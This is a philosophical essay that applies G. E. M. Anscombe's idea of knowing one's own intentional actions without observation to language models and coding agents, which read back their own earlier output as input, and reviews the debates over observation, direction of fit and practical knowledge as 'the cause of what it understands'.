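# Knowing What One Is Doing Without Observation: Anscombe's Idea and Language Models That Read Back Their Own Output

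## How a language model comes to read its own words, and why that looks like a problem

In the philosophy of action, practical knowledge is the knowledge people have of what they are intentionally doing. The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people have this knowledge without observing themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of writing on a board. I have to look at the board to know what someone else is writing, but not to know what I am writing. Someone who is asked "What are you doing?" while working can normally answer at once, without checking.

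People now ask software the same question. A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and programs that use such models can edit files, run other programs and search the web. A user can interrupt one of these systems, ask what it is doing, and usually get a sensible answer. But the answer seems to have a different source. The model writes in small pieces, and each piece is fed back to it as input, so by the time the user asks, the input includes a record of what the model has written so far. The model seems to find out what it is doing by reading, as an audience finds out what the person at the board is writing. Whether this is right depends first on how the model produces its text.

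### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes the process in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and an English token is about three quarters of a word on average. The phrase "Elephants don't play" is five tokens: "Ele", "phants", "don", "'t" and "play". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through 96 successive blocks of computation, and calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. One run from the input so far to these probabilities is called a forward pass.

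A forward pass therefore ends in a spread of probabilities rather than a single word, with "chess" perhaps well ahead of "video games". Sampling then draws one token at random from that spread, which Barandiaran and Almendros compare to spinning a roulette wheel whose segments differ in size. The drawn token goes onto the end of the input, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. This continues until sampling produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

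In the notation of Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, each pass computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. A model that generates text in this way is autoregressive. Two things about the formula matter here. The draw happens after the pass is over, so the network gets the result only as part of the input to the next pass. And the tokens to the right of the bar form a single sequence. Some of them may be a user's words and some may be words the model produced a moment ago, but they all enter as tokens.

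Chat interfaces hide this. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, describes how a simple question-answering system gets a dialogue out of a model that only continues text. The system starts with a script the user doesn't see, a sample conversation between a user and a clever bot, then adds the user's question and the bot's name followed by a colon. The model supplies the next line of the script. Today's chat models have had post-training, a later stage of training that shapes them into assistants, and special marker tokens have replaced the names in the script. But Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a software library for running models, states, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". Without the marker that opens its turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A developer can also write the first words of the model's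 reply, a technique known as prefill, and the model will continue from there.

A token that the model wrote comes back through the same input channel as a token that a user wrote, and the whole puzzle depends on this fact. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly write that every entry in a model's context has the same token form and that only the header naming the role differs.

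A network may treat its own text differently from other text even though both arrive through the same channel. Li and colleagues placed identical texts in the model's own turn, in the user's turn and in a system message (standing instructions to the model). In 13 of 25 openly available models, the internal representations distinguished the version in the model's own turn from the others, and seven of those 13 could also answer correctly, when asked, that the message was theirs. But the researchers had supplied the text in every case, so the 13 models were registering a label that someone else can attach.

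### From writing to acting

Engineers turn a model that writes into a system that does things by adding a harness, which is ordinary program code that calls the model, carries out its commands and determines what goes into its next input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as a model plus a harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and the model work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and the command's output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This may happen hundreds of times before the model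 produces a message for the user. Normally, each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, unchanged.

This accumulated text, the transcript, consists of instructions, the model's own tokens, tool calls and tool outputs. A model can process only a limited amount of it in one call. This limit is the context window, which Bolin defines as the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that one call can use. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, and later models have much larger ones. When a Codex transcript is about to exceed the window, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, so the model may receive the agent's early actions only in condensed form.

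Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language model as a memory-less function from a prompt to an answer. Its parameters don't change between calls, so an earlier call can affect the next one only through the transcript included in the new prompt. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) accordingly identifies an agent's working memory with the model's context, which is in effect all the agent's previous states and actions strung together.

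### An agent renames a function

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to rename the function `load_config` to `read_config` across a code base. The model writes an edit command that replaces every occurrence of the old name with the new one. The harness runs the command and returns "3 files changed". Before the agent runs the tests, the programmer interrupts to ask, "What are you doing?" The model generates the answer that it is renaming `load_config` to `read_config` and still has to run the tests.

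| Entry in the transcript | Where it came from | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The request to rename the function | The programmer | An instruction from outside |
| The edit command | The model, token by token | The agent's own act |
| "3 files changed" | The harness, after running the command | A report from the world |
| "What are you doing?" | The programmer | A question from outside |
| The answer | The model, token by token | The agent's own act, and also a statement about its acts |

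Real systems assign role labels in roughly this way. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for such prompts, puts earlier outputs, reasoning and chosen actions under the assistant role, and external input, observations and tool results under the user and tool roles. So text from the file system can carry the same label as text from a person.

The edit command is the awkward entry, because writing it doesn't by itself change any files. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) separates the tokens that a model generates from the action that reaches the environment. In that paper, a parser made of fixed code extracts an executable command from the tokens, and only that command has effects. In the renaming case, the model emits a string, and the files change when the harness extracts the command and runs it. If the disk is write-protected, the model still emits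 the string, but the files stay the same. Still, when the command succeeds, it would be odd to deny that the agent changed the files.

Anscombe pointed out that one action has many descriptions, and that an agent may know it under some of them and not others. Here the agent is emitting a command, renaming a function and changing three files. It may also be wrecking a colleague's unfinished work, though the transcript contains nothing about that. The command doesn't include the number of files, so the agent needs the report to know that it changed three, as a human programmer would. But a human programmer could describe the action as "renaming the function" even with the screen switched off.

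If the line "3 files changed" were removed, the agent could still say what it is doing by reading the command. But suppose someone replaced the edit command in the transcript with one that deletes the function `load_config`. If the model has only the text to go on, it should report that it is deleting `load_config`. We would expect a human programmer to object that this isn't what she did.

### The transcript argument

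The suspicion can now take the form of an argument with three premises.

1. Practical knowledge is not observational.
2. A model's only access to its own doings is its earlier tokens and the tool outputs in its input.
3. Taking these in is observation.
4. So a model has no practical knowledge of what it is doing.

The conclusion follows, provided that "observation" means the same thing in premises 1 and 3. In everyday use, any intake of information might count as observation, but it is far from obvious that Anscombe used the word so broadly.

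Premise 1 is Anscombe's, and philosophers dispute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view, developed most fully by Sarah Paul, that people infer what they are doing from what they know of their own intentions, too quickly to notice the inference. If Paul is right, the contrast with the model is smaller, because people would also be working from evidence, though of a more private sort. Assessing the premise requires a closer look at what Anscombe meant by knowledge without observation, and at her further claim that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands".

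Premise 2, the claim about access, is empirical, and Barandiaran and Almendros come close to asserting it. They find no internal state or memory in the architecture. After training, they write, processing leaves no trace in the system except the history of outputs that the loop feeds back in. They compare GPT to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he has left for himself. On this picture, the renaming agent reads its own edit command much as Shelby reads his own notes.

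The weak spot is the word "only". Working systems also store intermediate results from earlier positions in a key-value cache, and later positions use them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations and to distinguish them from text input. Four other questions bear on premise 2: what passes from one step to the next besides the text, whether models represent words before they write them, whether random sampling keeps a model from knowing its next action, and whether models can tell their own words from words someone else has inserted into their output.

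Premise 3 is mostly a conceptual matter. People hear themselves talk, but nobody supposes that this is how they find out what they are saying. A language model reading its own output may be more like that than like someone reading a stranger's log. Judging this requires evidence about people who take ownership of actions and choices that weren't theirs, and an account of when reading one's own output counts as observation. It also matters where the acting system ends. If the context window is part of that system, consulting it may be closer to remembering than to looking something up.

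Even if premise 2 or premise 3 is false, it doesn't follow that models have practical knowledge. Something in a forward pass would also have to play the role that Anscombe gives to such knowledge, and whether anything does is a separate question from all three premises.

The transcript argument is also narrower than some better-known doubts about language models. It concerns how a model gets information about what it is doing, and it would apply equally to a system that reasoned very well. It does not commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring from the fact that training rewards next-token prediction that models do nothing else.

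The argument also doesn't settle whether models have knowledge of any kind. The agent may still know that it is renaming a function, in the way that a colleague with access to the same log could know it. Anscombe calls this kind of knowledge, which is derived from the facts, "speculative". Shanahan would deny the bare model even this, since on his view it only predicts sequences and cannot check its words against the world, though he allows that it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs. People who share his view will think the argument's conclusion true but too modest, while those who credit models with a great deal of knowledge can also accept it and add that models know about their own work by reading their output.

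## What Anscombe meant by knowledge without observation

Whether the transcript argument works depends on what Anscombe meant by "observation". She uses the word in a narrow sense, which she introduces in section 8 of *Intention* with an example that does not involve intention.

### The bent knee

Someone sitting at a desk, with her legs out of sight, can usually say whether her left knee is bent. Anscombe holds that she knows this without observation, because "nothing shews" her the position of her limbs. She doesn't rely on a sign, such as a tingle in the knee, to tell that it is bent.

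On this account, we can speak of observing something when there is a "separately describable" sensation and having it is our criterion for saying what we say. A tingle would qualify, because the woman could describe it without mentioning the position of her leg and could in principle learn to judge the position by it. "The feeling of my knee being bent" would not qualify, because she can't describe that feeling without mentioning the position she is supposed to learn from it.

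In *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, Teichman (2022) traces the idea to Anscombe's mentor, Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein describes letting his index finger swing gently back and forth. He feels almost nothing, perhaps a slight tension in the fingertip and nothing at all in the joint, yet he can describe the movement exactly. It is hard to see how such a faint feeling could be the source of such an exact description.

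Anscombe doesn't deny that sensation plays a part. In section 28 she allows that a person may know that her leg is bent because she has sensations. She denies only that the person knows it by identifying those sensations. Longworth (2019), in *Sharing Non-Observational Knowledge*, compares a passage in Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates grants that he couldn't carry out his decisions without bones and sinews, but thinks it careless to call them the cause of what he does. Sensations in the leg may likewise make the knowledge possible without being what the person goes by. (The philosopher Tyler Burge says something similar about memory, which lets us follow a long proof without being one of its premises.)

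Anscombe says the woman at the desk has knowledge, and is not merely able to say, because she could be wrong and somebody looking under the desk could correct her. By contrast, a person can say where a pain is but doesn't strictly know it, because there is no difference between knowing where it hurts and merely thinking one knows.

A person can also have this kind of knowledge of things other than her actions. Another of Anscombe's examples in section 8 is the muscular spasm people sometimes have while dropping off to sleep, which nobody does on purpose. She introduced the class of things known without observation so that she could define some movements as involuntary without assuming that we already understand "voluntary". Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, adds the case of someone who falls over from dizziness. She may know without observation that she is falling,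 and even that the dizziness is making her fall, but she isn't falling intentionally.

So knowledge can be non-observational without being practical. Longworth classes knowledge of the position of one's limbs as speculative, since the leg's position brings about the knowledge and not the other way round. If a language model turned out to know what it was doing without observing it, that alone wouldn't give it practical knowledge, because it might know its output only in the way we know the position of our limbs.

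### The yellow wall

Anscombe then claims that people know all their intentional actions without observation. Suppose a man crossing a road notices that he is operating the traffic lights. If someone asks him why he is doing that, he may reply that he knew he was doing it only because he observed it. This answer shows that he wasn't operating the lights intentionally. He wouldn't give the same answer about crossing the road, because he is doing that intentionally.

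Anscombe raises the obvious objection herself in section 28. A man painting a wall yellow may know without looking how his arm is moving, but whether the wall is turning yellow is a fact about the wall, and it seems unreasonable to say that he knows it without observation. The same goes for any action we describe in terms of more than bodily movement, which is nearly all of them.

Anscombe replies that the painter relies on observation when forming his intention. Before he starts, he reads the label on the tin. He has seen what paint does to plaster, and he may have taken a shop assistant's word that one coat is enough. An intention can draw on observation, inference, hearsay and even, Anscombe adds, superstition. From these sources the painter gets the opinion that if he does certain things, the wall will turn yellow, so he can form the intention of turning it yellow by doing them. If the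 opinion is correct and he goes ahead, he is painting the wall yellow intentionally, and he knows without observation that he is doing so.

Observation also helps while the work is going on. Haddock's *Knowledge Aided by Observation* starts from a remark in section 29 that observation is only an aid here, as "the eyes are an aid in writing". A woman writing a letter watches the page to keep her lines straight, not to find out what word she is writing. Her eyes help her write well, but she doesn't base her account of what she is doing on what she sees.

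This explains how the painter can have an intention about the wall, but it is less clear that it explains how he can know anything about the wall. Suppose someone has put white paint in a tin with a yellow label. Schwenkler (2011), in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, points out that the man is then not painting the wall yellow, though he is trying to. If he works with his eyes shut, he can't tell this case from one where the paint is yellow. Why, then, should we say that he knows he is painting the wall yellow when the paint is yellow, rather than that he just happens to be right?

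### One object of knowledge or two

One answer divides the knowledge in two. The painter knows without observation what he intends, and he finds out by looking whether it is happening. Schwenkler cites Keith Donnellan's 1963 paper "Knowing what I am doing" as an explicit statement of this two-factor view. There is a good argument for it. The truth of the painter's claim to be painting the wall yellow depends on the colour on the wall, and it seems that he could know about that colour only through something sensitive to it. His claim that he intends to paint the wall yellow remains true whatever the wall looks like. If different facts would make the two claims false, they look like two separate pieces of knowledge.

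Anscombe states the worry fully in section 29. Opening a window can only be making certain movements with a certain result, so knowing that one is opening it must be knowing that this is taking place. But if there are two ways of knowing, it seems there must be two objects of knowledge. *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun, 2016) explains why this case is more puzzling than ordinary cases of knowing one thing in several ways, such as by memory and by sight. The agent's knowledge is supposed to be direct and independent of anyone's observation, yet it concerns something away from the agent's body, where observation seems to be the only source of information.

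Even so, Anscombe rejects the two-factor view, mostly by asking what the inner object could be. It can't be a conscious episode such as saying to oneself "I hereby intend to be honest", because, as Speaks reconstructs section 27, someone could say those words to himself as a joke. Nor can it be the bodily movement that starts everything else. In section 30, a physiologist wants a man to lower his arm at the speed at which it would fall. The physiologist builds a device in which an object stays level if the man works a pump handle by moving his arm that way, and tells him only to keep the object level. With practice the man succeeds. He can say exactly what he is doing to the object but hardly anything about his arm. So he doesn't know his bodily movement better than he knows what he is doing to the object.

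Anscombe's slogan is "I do what happens". The painter's action is the wall's turning yellow under his brush, not an inner effort that comes before it. Özaltun says that if we deny this, and an agent's own knowledge stops at her intention, then her thoughts about what she is doing match the world only as a daydream might happen to come true, and she becomes a bystander to her own actions. But Anscombe also rejects the view that I really do, in the intentional sense, whatever I think I am doing. A man with white paint on his brush isn't painting a wall yellow, however sincerely he thinks so.

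Speaks points out that Anscombe's case against the two-factor view doesn't consider a position many philosophers now hold. They take an intention to be a brain state that counts as an intention because of how it relates to other brain states and to events outside the brain. Such a state is neither a conscious episode nor a muscle contraction, so her search for the inner object doesn't rule it out, though the bystander problem still applies. This version of the two-factor view would also be the easiest to apply to a neural network.

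In section 31 Anscombe compares an agent's statement to an order, but finds the comparison inadequate. In section 32 she considers a man who says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. We say that he pressed the wrong button, not that he described his action badly. This leads her to suggest that modern philosophy has lost the older idea of practical knowledge, which she later describes, following Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands".

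### Whether perception can drop out

Schwenkler uses the yellow wall example to challenge the view that "without observation" means "without using the senses". Many actions require changes beyond the agent's body, and often the agent can know only by perception that those changes are taking place. So it seems that agents often know only by perception what they are intentionally doing.

Kieran Setiya denies that an agent needs perception to know what she is doing. On his view, intending to do something partly consists in believing that one is doing it or will do it. The agent's know-how and her knowledge that she can do it together justify this belief. Schwenkler's counterexample is someone painting a wall a perfectly uniform shade of yellow. He knows how to do it and believes he is doing it, but getting the paint just right is tricky, and he has to see how the paint is going on.

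Sarah Paul argues that we infer what we are doing from what we intend, which is in some ways a more modest view. The painter knows what he intends, that he usually does what he intends, that he is capable of this job, and that nothing seems to be in the way. From this he concludes that he is painting the wall yellow. He may have used his senses to check the circumstances, but he hasn't observed the action itself. Paul's account needs no special kind of knowledge of action and no unexplained access to what is happening to the wall.

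Schwenkler objects that a friend who knew the painter's intention and his record could draw the same inference and be equally justified. The painter would then have special knowledge of his intention but not of his action. I doubt that this would worry Paul much, since whether people have special knowledge of the action itself is the point in dispute. The other objection seems stronger. A helmsman steering a boat through a narrow passage in a storm has reason to doubt that she will manage it, so she can't rely on the usual inference and has to look where the boat is going. Yet if she is steering through the passage, she is doing it intentionally. If Paul replied that the helmsman knows partly by observation, the account would no longer show that people know all their intentional actions without observing them.

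Richard Moran uses J. David Velleman's example of a man who is walking up Fifth Avenue and can't remember what he is doing. The man can see the traffic and the street signs, but he can't tell from them where he was going. Moran concludes that observation can reveal what happens, but that the agent knows without observation the descriptions under which what happens is his intentional action. Schwenkler answers that things may look different to a man who is walking with a purpose, so the example doesn't show that the man had extra knowledge that didn't come from observation before he forgot what he was doing. He also thinks that Moran has come close to the two-factor view.

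Schwenkler's solution is to define observation by the role knowledge plays in action rather than by its source. Knowledge that comes through the senses can be non-observational if it guides the action it is about. In an example he borrows from Brian O'Shaughnessy, a conductor must hear the orchestra to go on conducting, but he listens in order to bring the music out as he intends, not as an observer. If the strings drift, he corrects them. The man crossing the road also knows about the traffic lights, but that knowledge makes no difference to what he does.

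Schwenkler's account fits the conductor, the painter and the helmsman well, but it can't be what Anscombe meant by "without observation" in section 8. The woman at the desk knows without observation that her knee is bent, even though she isn't keeping it bent by knowing this. Schwenkler explains what is special about knowing one's actions, rather than what observation is.

John McDowell agrees that an agent may need her senses to know what she is doing, because what she knows is an event in the objective world. Haddock replies that no reader of Anscombe would deny this, and that the hard part is saying what kind of help the senses give. Suppose a woman opening a window learns by sight that this body is opening this window, and then adds that this body is hers. She would be working out what she is doing from evidence, which is what describing the senses as an aid was meant to rule out. Haddock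 proposes instead that she sees the window as the thing she is acting on. On this view, her knowledge is a single act with two aspects, and under one of them it is knowledge by observation.

That means giving up part of the slogan, but it allows a useful distinction between knowing what one is doing and knowing how far one has got. If someone covers the woman's eyes from behind, she may still know that she is opening the window but no longer know how far she has got. In the renaming example, the agent learns how far it has got from the line "3 files changed".

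### Entitlement instead of evidence

If agents don't rely on evidence, something else has to justify their beliefs about what they are doing. Lucy O'Brien and Yannig Luthra appeal to what Burge calls entitlement, a right to hold a belief without evidence for it. Luthra argues that norms of practical reasoning apply to us, and that we can comply with them only by acting intentionally. But a norm can't apply to someone who could never have good reason to believe she was complying with it. For example, nobody has a duty to keep her heart at exactly 80 beats a minute if she has no way to tell whether it is. So we must have some warrant for our beliefs about our intentional actions.

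Lam (2023), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, asks whether this argument is supposed to prove that we have a non-observational entitlement or to explain how we come to have one. As a proof, it shows too little. It concludes only that our beliefs have some warrant, and even a philosopher who thought we knew our actions by watching ourselves would accept that. As an explanation, it seems to get the order backwards. Having the warrant is part of being able to comply with the norms, and we normally use what people can do to help explain what they ought to do, not the reverse. Lam allows that someone might defend an exception here. He is criticizing this way of explaining non-observational knowledge, and doesn't argue that we lack such knowledge.

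Lam also counts every form of noticing as observation, including the sense of where one's limbs are. By that definition, the woman at the desk observes her knee. This is an acceptable use of the word, but an argument that relies on it can't also rely on section 8.

### Three hard cases

Anscombe once wrote "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She asks whether, when she said what she was writing, she should have added the condition that her intention was being carried out. Özaltun takes her point to be that the plain statement is a claim about the board, not shorthand for one with that condition attached. She could still observe the scrape of the chalk by touch, but that would hardly tell her which words she was writing. She could describe the sensation separately, and she didn't rely on it to know what she was writing.

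Suppose a man is writing with a pen that has run dry, and he hasn't noticed. In Anscombe's version, something goes wrong with the chalk and no words appear. She remarks that it would be a funny sort of knowledge that was still knowledge when what it was knowledge of was not the case. Teichman thinks she accepts this funny sort of knowledge: the writer knows what he is writing, and the fault lies in the execution. Özaltun thinks she is making fun of the idea, and that the writer knows nothing about what he has written because he hasn't written anything. Özaltun's reading fits section 8 better, where knowledge requires a contrast between knowing and merely thinking one knows, and the man with the dry pen merely thinks he knows. But Teichman sees no difference, in such cases, between having known and been corrected and having only thought one knew, so the disagreement may be smaller than it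 looks. Both accept that the man's mistake was not a misreading of evidence.

The dry pen resembles Donald Davidson's more famous example, which Shepherd and Carter (2022) quote. A man presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies, without any confidence that he is succeeding. If he is succeeding, he is doing it intentionally, so it seems that people can act intentionally without knowing what they are doing. *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (Kirley) describes a newer defence, on which the relevant knowledge is a judgement about an action in progress. The man might know that he is making copies without knowing that ten will come out. This defence helps only if he really is making copies. Schwenkler quotes Kevin Falvey's example of someone who puts a kettle on a broken stove. Once she learns about the stove, she should say that she was trying to make tea, not that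 she was making it.

A man hears a bell, looks round, and finds his own elbow on the button. Haddock sets out a case like this as an inference. The man observes that a certain person is ringing the bell, adds that he is that person, and concludes that he is ringing it. Until he realizes that he is that person, he can know, in a sense, who is ringing the bell and still wonder whether it is him. If he likes the sound and keeps his elbow where it is, he starts ringing the bell intentionally. The noise is the same as before, but he no longer needs to hear it to know what he is doing.

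### When knowledge of one's own action is observational

Anscombe gives no formal definition of observation, but sections 8 and 28 contain enough to build one. The definition has to replace her talk of sensations with something more general. Otherwise a system without sensations could never observe anything, and the transcript argument would not apply to it, merely because of how the definition was worded. Let S be any system that can report what it is doing, and let p be the proposition that S is doing a certain thing. S knows p by observation if S knows p and some item X meets three conditions.

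1. S takes in X, and can identify X without already judging that p.
2. S goes by X. Without X, S would have no answer, and if a misleading item took X's place, S would give the wrong answer which that item suggested, even with its intentions unchanged.
3. X bears on S's answer directly, and not only by helping S to decide what to do or to do it well.

S also knows p by observation if it infers p from something else it knows by observation, as the man with his elbow on the button does.

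Condition 1 is about what S itself can identify. A physiologist could describe the nerve signals from the woman's knee without mentioning its position, and those signals surely affect her answer. But she doesn't identify them, so she doesn't observe them. Condition 2 explains why writing with one's eyes shut is such a good test. The writer can't see the board, but she can still say what she is writing. With her eyes open, she could also read the board, and then she would know what she is writing both by observation and without it.

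Condition 3 distinguishes an aid to knowledge from a ground for it. While the painter is working, the label on the tin affects what he says he is doing only because he used it to choose the tin, so he isn't relying on observation to answer. He would be relying on observation if he forgot the colour over lunch and read the label to find out.

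## What it means for knowledge to cause what it understands

Knowledge without observation is defined by the absence of observation, and a person can have it without doing anything, as the woman with the bent knee does. In section 32 of *Intention*, Anscombe turns to what makes an agent's knowledge practical, beginning with the example of a man out shopping.

### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe imagines a man who goes round a town buying the things on a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. At the end, the two lists may have the same words on them. But if the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record, whereas if the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he did. He could not correct that mistake by changing the word on his list to "margarine".

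A shopping list expresses an intention if the shopper wrote it and works as an order if his wife did. In either case, if what he buys doesn't match the list, the mistake is usually in the shopping. But he may have made no mistake if the shop had run out of butter or he decided that it wasn't worth the price.

Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the example in those terms. The detective's list is supposed to fit the basket, so he amends the list if the two differ, whereas the basket is supposed to fit the shopper's list.

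Direction of fit can't be the full explanation, though, because an order has the same direction of fit as an intention but isn't knowledge. The wife who writes "butter" doesn't know from doing so that her husband is buying butter. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, also warns against equating the two ideas, and looks instead at how people react to a mismatch. If the shopper means to buy butter but sees that he has picked up margarine, he puts it back and looks for butter. If he had picked up the packet only to see what it was, he would change his mind about what he was holding. He uses the judgement "I am picking up butter" to control what he does when he means to buy butter, but only to keep track of what he does when he is just curious.

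If the man says "I am buying butter" as he walks out with margarine, what he says is still false. Schwenkler quotes Haddock, who says that the mistake is in the performance and not in the judgement, yet "a mistake was in the judgement". So a judgement can set the standard for an action and still not be knowledge, if the action doesn't meet that standard.

### Aquinas and the architect

A version of Anscombe's phrase "the cause of what it understands" appears in an objection in Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, in the article *Whether happiness is an operation of the speculative, or of the practical intellect*. The objector argues that happiness is practical because it consists in becoming like God, and people are like God through their practical intellect, "which is the cause of things understood", rather than through their speculative intellect, which gets its knowledge from things. Aquinas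 rejects this conclusion but accepts the likeness as only "one of proportion", meaning that the practical intellect is related to what it knows as God is related to what God knows.

A puzzle about God's knowledge lies behind the comparison. Medieval thinkers held that God depends on nothing outside himself, so he couldn't have learned about the world the way we normally think knowledge is gained, by taking in what is already there. Schwenkler quotes Augustine's answer, that God created things because he knew them, and did not come to know them because he had created them. Aquinas compares this to an architect, whose knowledge comes before the house and is the standard the house has to meet, whereas other people learn about the house from the house itself.

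For Aquinas, knowledge can be practical in its object, its manner and its purpose. The object must be something the knower can produce. The manner is practical if the knower thinks about how to produce it, and the purpose is practical if the knower does so in order to produce it. When a builder works out how one might build a house, purely out of interest, his knowledge is practical in object and manner but not in purpose. Schwenkler's own example is Vashti, a cook making a soufflé. She couldn't be cracking an egg intentionally unless she knew it was an egg, but this knowledge is speculative because she has no power to make it an egg or anything else.

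Unlike Aquinas's God, people need materials, and materials can fail. In section 45, Anscombe imagines a man who directs a building project purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting any reports. She says his knowledge of what is done is practical knowledge, then asks how it can be knowledge if nobody carries out the orders. Schwenkler thinks she makes human knowledge too much like God's here.

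It is unclear how much of Aquinas's theory Anscombe meant to adopt. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, allows that she may have borrowed only a handy slogan. But Anscombe told her daughter that people became prejudiced when they heard that a thought came from Aquinas, so she may have taken more from him than she said.

### Velleman's complaint

J. David Velleman complained that Anscombe's conception of practical knowledge seemed "not just causally perverse but epistemically mysterious", though he later softened this. Usually the fact comes first and the knowledge depends on it. For example, I know the kettle is boiling because it is boiling. If the knowledge has to come first, there seems to be nothing yet to know, which looks perverse. And if the agent doesn't get her knowledge from the facts, it is a mystery why she should be right about them.

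Velleman's theory keeps the slogan and takes "cause" in its most familiar sense, that of an efficient cause, which brings about a change as the blow of an axe brings down a tree. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote his view that intentions are "self-fulfilling expectations that are motivated by a desire for their fulfillment". A woman expects to get up now, wants that expectation to come true, and gets up. An insomniac's belief that he won't fall asleep can also fulfil itself by keeping him awake, but he doesn't intend to lie awake. The desire is needed to exclude such cases. Setiya also thinks that the belief involved in intending helps to bring the action about. There is nothing perverse about this, since predictions sometimes cause what they predict.

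This reading requires a state of the agent to cause the action in the right way, and the right way is hard to specify. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, uses an example from Alfred Mele. A philosopher intends to knock over his glass of water to distract his commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over. His intention has caused what he intended, but by accident. We can't exclude such cases by requiring the intention to cause the action directly, because ordinary intentions also work through intermediate events in the nervous system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* points out. A causal theorist can add that an intention must sustain and guide the movement. Paul finds some proposals of this kind promising, but says that none is generally accepted.

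### Making it the action it is

Anscombe seems to have meant a different sort of cause. She wrote that without practical knowledge, what happens "does not come under the description" of an execution of intentions. Many readers, including Richard Moran, take her to mean what Aristotelians call a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is.

Paul explains the idea with the example of someone raising an arm to signal that an assassination should go ahead. The same movement could have been a stretch, a vote or an attempt to hail a taxi. The setting excludes some of these, since nobody can hail a taxi on a desert island. But when the setting allows all of them, only the agent's own understanding can settle which action it was. In Moran's words, the agent's conception of what he is doing "has some claim to determine what the action itself is".

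In *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, Newstead (2009) builds on Moran and identifies practical knowledge with knowledge of one's reasons for acting. An agent reasons from an aim to the means, and these steps supply the descriptions under which the action is intentional. Newstead's example is Harry Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb. If Truman had not reasoned that dropping it would end the war quickly, he would not have been intentionally acting to end the war quickly, even if it had ended just as soon.

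Michael Thompson goes further and denies that intending is a mental state. On his view, someone who intends to walk home is already on the way to walking home intentionally, though he may have made too little progress to mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the case of a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. If he isn't on the way to doing what he intends, Thompson's theory is false, but if he is, he is on the way to doing something that has become impossible.

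The formal reading avoids the charge of perversity, because the knowledge doesn't have to exist before the action and bring it about. It also explains what went wrong with the glass of water. The philosopher didn't think of his trembling as a way of distracting anyone, so it wasn't an act of distracting. But the reading may not cover everything people do. Setiya argues in *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge* (2016) that such knowledge is a formal cause only when its object is "formally the description of an executed intention". Greeting and promising are plausible examples, since perhaps nobody can do either except intentionally. Knocking over a glass is not, because people often do it by accident.

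A more serious worry is that the knowledge might make no difference to how anything moves. Anscombe mentions Wittgenstein's image of leaves that say "Now I'll go this way" and "now I'll go that way" as the wind blows them. Even if the leaves were always right and had a plan into which each movement fit, the wind alone would be moving them. Schwenkler concludes that an agent's knowledge must affect the movements themselves as well as the descriptions that apply to them.

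Paul has another objection, based on Anscombe's story of a man pumping poisoned water into the cistern of a house. In Paul's version, two gardeners do this, one because he wants to kill the occupants, who are evil politicians, and the other just to earn his pay. Both know without observation that they are poisoning the occupants. If such knowledge determines what action a person performs, then the indifferent gardener seems to intend the poisoning as much as the murderous one does, and we can no longer distinguish an aim from a foreseen side effect.

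Anscombe suggests telling the two men apart by saying to each that the poison is old and won't work. The murderous gardener will probably be annoyed or look for fresher poison, while the indifferent one will carry on pumping. Schwenkler accordingly holds that a person's knowledge that he is poisoning someone is practical only if he uses it to keep the poisoning on course. This seems to be the right answer to Paul, but it concedes a good deal to her argument that causal theories handle side effects better. The difference between the gardeners now depends on what their states of mind would lead them to do.

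### Knowing how

Some philosophers start from the agent's skill instead. Anselm Müller finds six characterizations of agents' knowledge in *Intention*, one of which is that it involves knowing how to do certain things. On a skill-based reading, a typist knows that she is typing "Thursday" because she knows how to type it and is now exercising that ability. Having the ability isn't enough, since Vashti knows how to make a soufflé even on mornings when she gives her daughter cereal instead. Schwenkler describes agents' knowledge as a first-personal way of knowing what is happening when one exercises a practical ability, but he doesn't reduce it to know-how.

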